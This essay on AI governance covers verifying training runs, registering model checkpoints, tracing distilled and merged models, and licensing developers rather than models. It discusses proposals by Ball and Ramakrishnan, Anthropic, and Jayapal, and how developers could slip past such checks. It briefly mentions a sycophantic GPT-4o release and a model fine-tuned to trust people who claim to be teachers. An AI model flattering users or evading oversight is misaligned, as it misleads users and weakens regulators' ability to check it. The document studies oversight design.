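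One tool makes the developer commit to its random choices, such as the order of the data, before training, so that it can't pick convenient ones afterwards. Another relies on models briefly memorizing what they have just seen. If the training transcript lists a batch of text just before a checkpoint, the model at that checkpoint should predict the batch unusually well compared with similar text it hasn't seen yet. If it doesn't, the developer probably left the batch out. In experiments, these checks caught a wide range of attempts to cheat, including all the attacks known from earlier work on proving that a training run took place. A few hundred secretly added examples would be harder to catch, because their effect could be smaller than the usual rounding differences.

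Shavit's scheme covers large training runs on specialized chips and excludes consumer devices, so it would not cover an adapter trained on a single graphics card.

### Signed records and hardware attestation

Erfan and colleagues describe four newer projects that try to create trustworthy records during training. AIBoMGen produces a signed list of the datasets, software environment and hashes involved in training a model. Atlas records a model's history using public logs and protected areas inside processors. Laminator and AICert use hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement with a built-in key. AICert's statements link the training settings and the hashes of the datasets to the resulting model.

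A developer's signature proves who made a record and that nobody has altered it since, but the record could still be false. Hardware attestation is stronger evidence because the hardware produces the statement rather than the developer, though inspectors have to trust the chip maker. Neither method detects training that the developer did on other machines and left out of the record. Inspectors would want chip snapshots as well as attested records, because the snapshots could reveal the missing training.

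### Distilled models and merged models

A distilled model can learn a teacher's abilities without inheriting its weights. If a company trained a new model on thousands of Heron's answers about breaking into networks, the new model might learn to do it too. Comparing the two models' weights would show no connection, and *Training Leaves Traces* deliberately classes distilled models with unrelated ones. *Economies of Open Intelligence* defines derivation in a way that also excludes the new model. A test that compares answers might detect the resemblance, but it couldn't show whether distillation or fine-tuning caused it.

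A register would therefore need a separate entry for teacher models. This has a precedent in compute accounting, where Casper and colleagues recommend counting the compute used to train a teacher as part of the compute used to develop the student.

Merging creates the opposite problem, because a merged model's weights connect it to several parents. If a weight is 0.20 in one parent, 0.40 in the other and 0.28 in the merged model, the merge used 60% of the first and 40% of the second. Bin Adil and Aamir do this calculation on about half a million sampled weights at once. For one merge of three models, whose maker had published the proportions as 36%, 34% and 30%, they recovered 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. Their tool still labeled the case "ambiguous", because two of the parents were very similar and the merging method had added noise.

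The calculation works only if the examiner already has the right candidates. When the developers gave the tool a model's more distant ancestors but not its parent, it assigned 44% to a grandparent. Li and colleagues' method doesn't find a merged model's parents either, though it usually identifies the merged model as a descendant of the family's original model.

Merges also make it hard to define where a family ends. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators may want to cover "model families" instead of individual models. But if a family included every model linked to another member, directly or through other models, the largest family in the network that Wei and colleagues mapped would have 299,490 members. A regulator would need a narrower definition, such as all the models that descend from one pre-training run without merging in weights from another run.

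### What a register would record

A register of checkpoints could give each one an entry like this:

| What the entry records | What it would be used for | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the whole file and of each tensor | Identifying the checkpoint and finding identical parts in others | Anyone with the file |
| Hashes of all parents, and their proportions in a merge | Tracing inherited flaws | Anyone with the parents' and child's weights |
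| Teacher models | Tracing abilities that distillation passed on | Inspectors with access to the training data |
| The type of change, the data and the compute | Deciding which tests to repeat and who has duties under the EU's AI Act | Inspectors who rerun parts of the transcript |
| System prompt, tools and safeguards | Telling apart products that share weights | Inspectors with access to the live system |
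| The checkpoint that evaluators tested, and their results | Showing whether an approval covers this version | The evaluators |
| Where the checkpoint was in use, and when | Finding out which version a person was using | Business customers who keep logs, and cloud companies |

Entries should identify parents by hash, because a name such as "chat-latest" can refer to different models at different times. The parent's hash should also lead to an entry for the parent. If it doesn't, the office knows that part of the history is missing, whereas an empty parent field on Hugging Face could mean either that the model has no parent or that nobody filled it in. The last line of the table serves the same purpose as the software identification numbers that UN rules require for vehicles.

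Hugging Face already stores some of this, including each model's author, creation date, datasets and declared base model. Erfan and colleagues used an automatic tool to turn such information into standard machine-readable records for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The tool always filled in the required fields, but details such as a model's limitations were often missing because the developers hadn't written them down. A register that relied on developers to volunteer information would probably have the same gaps.

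An office could limit the work by registering only widely used models. The 97,940 models in that study are about 3% of those on the site. But a rarely downloaded model can still be dangerous, so the office would also need to register any model that descends from one it has licensed for dangerous abilities. A closed developer could create entries automatically whenever it saved or deployed a checkpoint. At Cursor's maximum rate, Composer would need 144 entries a month, which is manageable because recording a model's hash and parent takes far less time than testing it.

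For open models, independent researchers could check most claims about parentage and publish their results. For closed models, the office would need its own access. Developers could, for example, deposit encrypted copies of their weights for inspectors to open during an investigation. These copies would be valuable to thieves, so it might be safer for inspectors to bring their own software and run the comparisons on the developer's computers.

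A developer could still serve a checkpoint that it never registered. Inspectors might discover this by comparing the live service's answers with those of the registered checkpoint, as in model equality testing, or by finding that a snapshot on a chip matches no entry in the registry.

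## Licensing the developer instead of the model

Even with a complete register, an office would have to decide which of a company's many checkpoints to examine. Regulating the company instead of its models could avoid this. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that a developer's spending on AI should trigger legal duties, whatever models it has at the time. Dean Ball joined the White House's science and technology office after writing the paper, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

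### Why a company is easier to define than a model

Several reasons for licensing the developer instead of the model concern how models change and multiply. A law that requires a report on each new model has to define "new", and developers often make models by fine-tuning old ones, combining them or adding software to them. A definition that covered every small tweak would be unworkable, but a narrower one could easily miss the changes that matter, because nobody is sure which technical features make a model dangerous.

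Thresholds based on training compute have a similar problem. If a model keeps learning from its users, lawmakers have to decide whether the compute used to run it counts as training compute. Suppose it does, and the threshold is 10²⁶ operations. A model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train and uses 10²³ a day to answer users will cross the threshold after 800 days, even if it has learned almost nothing in that time.

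A model above the threshold might discover a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a model below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the law should cover the second model because the first helped to invent it, and whether it should also cover any models the second helps to invent. No weights pass from one model to the next, so the tests that trace a model's parentage wouldn't reveal the connection.

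Models can also be more dangerous together than separately. A developer might have a highly capable agent without secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has it. An office that examined them one at a time could reasonably approve both.

For these reasons, Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking than pharmaceuticals. A drugmaker's later actions don't usually make a drug it has already shipped riskier, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. The comparison fits a model like Composer, which Cursor can replace every five hours, better than it fits a file of weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

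The other reasons given for licensing developers have little to do with updates. A company might let a rival government steal a valuable algorithm, for example, or fail to vet an employee who sabotages its systems, and no test of a model would detect either failure.

### What the company would have to do

Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the rules should be. The mildest rules would require companies to disclose their riskiest activities. Stricter ones might require a company to appoint a chief risk officer or hire outside auditors for its riskiest decisions. Under the strictest, the government would oversee AI laboratories as closely as it does nuclear plants, with licenses and constant inspections.

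Their most useful suggestion for models that keep changing is to give companies two disclosure duties. At regular intervals, a company would report whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or deploying, and how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would have to disclose any major decision likely to add substantially to capability or to the risk of severe harm. These duties would apply whether the company called the result a new model, an update or a new system.

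The second checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview would probably have required a disclosure under this rule, even though it had the same name as the first. Cursor, if the rule covered it, could report on hundreds of Composer checkpoints at once. The sycophantic GPT-4o is a harder case, because OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy and so no result to report. But OpenAI would have had to list its tests, and a reader might have noticed that none of them measured sycophancy.

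The company still has to judge what counts as "substantial", which can be as hard as it was for AISI with ten attempts per checkpoint. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this, but reply that the difficulty lies in measuring capabilities and would exist under any law. Their rule removes disputes over what a model is called but not disputes over evidence, which seems a real improvement.

### Who is covered

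Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative threshold would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect lawmakers to update such a figure less often than a compute threshold, because the list of frontier companies changes more slowly than their models do.

Anthropic (2026) proposed a different test in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. A developer would meet it if it builds models that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train and has either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research and development budget above $1 billion. Under Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter plan, according to Broadband Breakfast, Congress would have to authorize any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, while smaller ones would apply to a new federal authority for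 a charter.

The table applies the three tests to invented companies.

| Company | Ball and Ramakrishnan's example | Anthropic's framework | Jayapal's charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth $50 billion, spends $2 billion on research, largest model took 10²⁶ operations | Covered | Covered | Congress decides |
| The same, but it builds many small models that each took under 10²⁵ | Covered | Not covered | Congress decides |
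| Worth $5 billion, spends $300 million, earns $600 million from a retrained version of someone else's large open model | Not covered | Depends on whether the original training counts | Congress decides |
| Worth $400 million, spends $50 million | Not covered | Not covered | The new authority decides |

The second company shows that Anthropic's test still depends partly on models. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may eventually need less compute, and says a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. Jayapal's plan is the broadest, but it doesn't define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a hospital that trains its own software would need a charter.

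A company could try to avoid a spending test by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, for example in banking and labor law, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic told Reuters that the draft was based on the June framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under the bill, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each company and its models, and would have 72 hours after an assessment to report an imminent risk.

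The June framework has two rules that would apply to updates. A developer would publish a system card when it released a model for general access that was "materially more capable" in a listed risk category than any covered model it had already deployed, or that had materially weaker safeguards than a comparable one. It would also publish a risk report at least every six months that covered any material changes in capability since the last report.

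The first rule compares each release with the strongest one before it, so small gains could add up without any release requiring a system card. The six-month report would show the total gain, but a dangerous increase could go unreported for months.

The bill may be less flexible than the framework. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a duty to publish reports on "new models", which brings back the question that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to avoid. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge, and the government would have to be able to foresee an imminent disaster, meaning over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. Under one option in the June framework, by contrast, an agency could stop a company from deploying further models until it had published missing reports. This would penalize a failure of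 the company's process without anyone having to prove that a particular model was about to cause a disaster.

Ramakrishnan called the bill "astonishingly bad", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. So even someone who helped make the case for company-level rules can find a company-level bill too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what makes a model safe. The limit on the Commerce Department matters for models that keep changing, because only Congress could fix a trigger that developers had learned to avoid.

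Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less critical of the draft. He thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways, but he liked that auditors would work for a company continuously and have better access to information. He also saw a reason to limit officials' powers, since a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse them.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company would revise the draft bill's parts on state law and was working on requirements for evaluators. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him in full. Stanciuc (2026) also reported the planned revision in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

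### A charter that expires

Jayapal's plan, a framework she had not introduced as a bill by late November 2026, is much closer to a license. A company would need a new approval every ten years. According to Broadband Breakfast, she modeled the system on the oversight of national banks. Executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Each company would have an independent chief safety officer who reported to the board, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.

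If Cursor shipped a checkpoint every five hours, it could release 17,520 versions of Composer between renewals of a ten-year license. Most of the oversight in that time would come from the quarterly certificates, each covering up to 438 checkpoints. An executive who could go to prison for a false certificate would have a strong reason to ask how the company had tested those checkpoints.

The plan would also require federal approval of each high-risk system before release, in addition to the developer's charter. Officials and certified nonprofits could keep testing systems in use, which would help with updates, but the plan as reported doesn't say which updates would need a new approval.

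### The developers' own triggers

Most company-level rules rely on someone inside the company to notice when an update is important enough to report. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company bring in independent auditors for decisions that its own risk protocol, or those of its peers, treats as high-stakes. How well this works depends on how well those protocols identify high-stakes decisions.

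Anthropic used to require a full assessment once a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last fully assessed model, or once six months of post-training improvements had accumulated. Effective compute adjusts for better methods, so if a new method gets the same result with half the computation, the same amount of computation counts as twice as much.

Suppose the developer of the fictional Heron fully assessed it in January, after training it with 2 × 10²⁵ operations. In March the developer trains a successor with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, using methods twice as efficient. Effective compute is 1.5 × 2 = 3 times the January level, so no assessment is due. In April it trains another model, again with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, using methods 1.4 times as efficient as those used in March. Effective compute is now 4.2 times the January level, and the rule requires an assessment.

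This rule sensibly compared each model with the last one assessed, so small gains added up. But suppose that in February the developer had briefly trained Heron on security tasks, doubling its success at hacking while using 1% more compute. The compute condition would not have triggered a new assessment, and the time condition might not have triggered one until July. A model retrained every five hours can go through up to 876 checkpoints in six months.

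Anthropic's 2026 policy replaces these numbers with the "significantly more capable" test, which the company applies itself. The test could catch the February change, but outsiders can't work out for themselves whether a model has met it.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved in the same direction. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework called for new tests whenever effective compute doubled. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Heron's March successor, at three times the January level, would have needed new tests under OpenAI's rule but not under the compute rules of the other two.

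OpenAI's 2025 framework instead covered incremental updates that brought unexpectedly large gains in capability, as well as changes in how people could use a model if those changes made the earlier safety reports inapplicable. The second condition would cover Heron's network scanner. The first requires the company to run some lighter test on every update, since it can't otherwise know whether a gain was unexpectedly large.

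Google DeepMind's 2025 framework set alert thresholds below the dangerous level. If the dangerous level were a 50% success rate on some attack, and models gained at most 10 points between tests, an alert at 40% would give enough warning. The method depends on the 10-point estimate. With Mythos Preview, AISI saw completions of Cooling Tower rise from none to 3 in 10 attempts within weeks, so the margin may need to be wide.

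### Safety cases during training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long written them. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before a frontier training run could continue, which would move approval from release to training.

The rule's main advantage is that it would cover models that never leave the company. An inspector wouldn't have to decide whether staff were testing a model or relying on it, because the developer would already have made its case during training.

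But the developer would have to argue about a model that doesn't exist yet. Suppose Heron's next version will take 8 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and the developer needs a safety case at 10²⁶, 2 × 10²⁶ and 4 × 10²⁶. At the second point, tests show that the model can't break into the practice network. To continue, the developer also has to show that the model won't learn to do so before the third point, or that the training environment would contain it if it did. The containment argument seems easier to support, because engineers can test the environment today.

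Pausing for reviews would also delay training. Three ten-day reviews would add a third to the schedule of a 90-day run. If the developer kept training during the reviews, each would cover a model that was already out of date. A rule for large runs would also miss small ones, such as the February course of security training.

A safety case can go out of date as easily as a test report. In 2024, Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed "dynamic" safety cases, borrowing from methods for self-driving vehicles. These tie each claim in the argument to measurements that software can check, so a bad reading shows the developer which part to revise. They demonstrated the idea on a template for hacking risks.

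Heron's safety case might claim that it failed all ten attacks on the practice network and that it had no network tools. When the developer adds the scanner, the second claim becomes false, and the software can flag it at once without running a new attack. The fine-tuning that taught Heron to trust people who claimed to be teachers would be harder to catch, because no claim would fail unless the developer had thought to measure that behavior.

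### Objections and replies

Wilf-Townsend points out that company-level rules could become less effective if users change models significantly after release. For example, a company could follow every procedure, and its model could still learn something dangerous in a customer's laboratory.

He suggests that regulators could govern how developers let their models change. For example, a company might have to limit what a model can learn from one customer, or undo the learning after a failed test. This can work while the company runs every copy on its own servers, though he warns that constantly monitoring individual copies would threaten users' privacy. If customers run the models on their own computers, the company may have no way to intervene. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they don't have a very good answer for dangerous models outside the leading companies.

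Internal models are a problem even when the company keeps full control. Kwon and Casper note that a company can fine-tune an internal model on its own code, connect it to other models and split it into variants for different jobs, with no release date to give outsiders a reason to look. They describe a system that a company assesses in January and adjusts daily through February. By March the system's abilities may be very different, but if the company judged each adjustment immaterial, it has disclosed nothing. In California and New York, the quarterly report that eventually follows is a summary without the underlying test data.

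Company-level rules at least cover unreleased models in principle. The regular disclosures that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose would include models that a developer is only training or storing. The risk reports in Anthropic's framework would cover internal models only if they were substantially riskier than the released ones, but Cimino says the draft bill would let a court halt internal use. All of these measures depend on what the company reports.

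To reduce that dependence, Kwon and Casper suggest auditable logs of every modification that inspectors can regularly access. They also consider starting a company's duties when an internal model does work the company relies on or has access to sensitive systems. A limit on the total compute used to run the model would be easier to verify, but it might not match the risk very well. They regard whistleblower protection as essential, because employees may be the only people who know that a company has broken the rules.

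Another objection is that nobody can tell whether a company's procedures work without testing some of its models. An auditor who checks only compliance, as in Illinois, could approve a process that lets every dangerous update through. But Ball and Ramakrishnan don't rule out model tests. They want a company's spending to determine whether it is covered, and they accept that some of its duties will concern particular models.

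An inspector could therefore test a random sample. Suppose a company ships 876 updates in six months and wrongly classifies 18 of them as minor. An inspector who examined 135 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 18, with less than a sixth of the work of examining them all. Finding one would be a reason to look at the company's whole process. If the company had made only one such mistake, the same sample would have about a 15% chance of finding it, so the most dangerous updates would still need a test that doesn't depend on random sampling.
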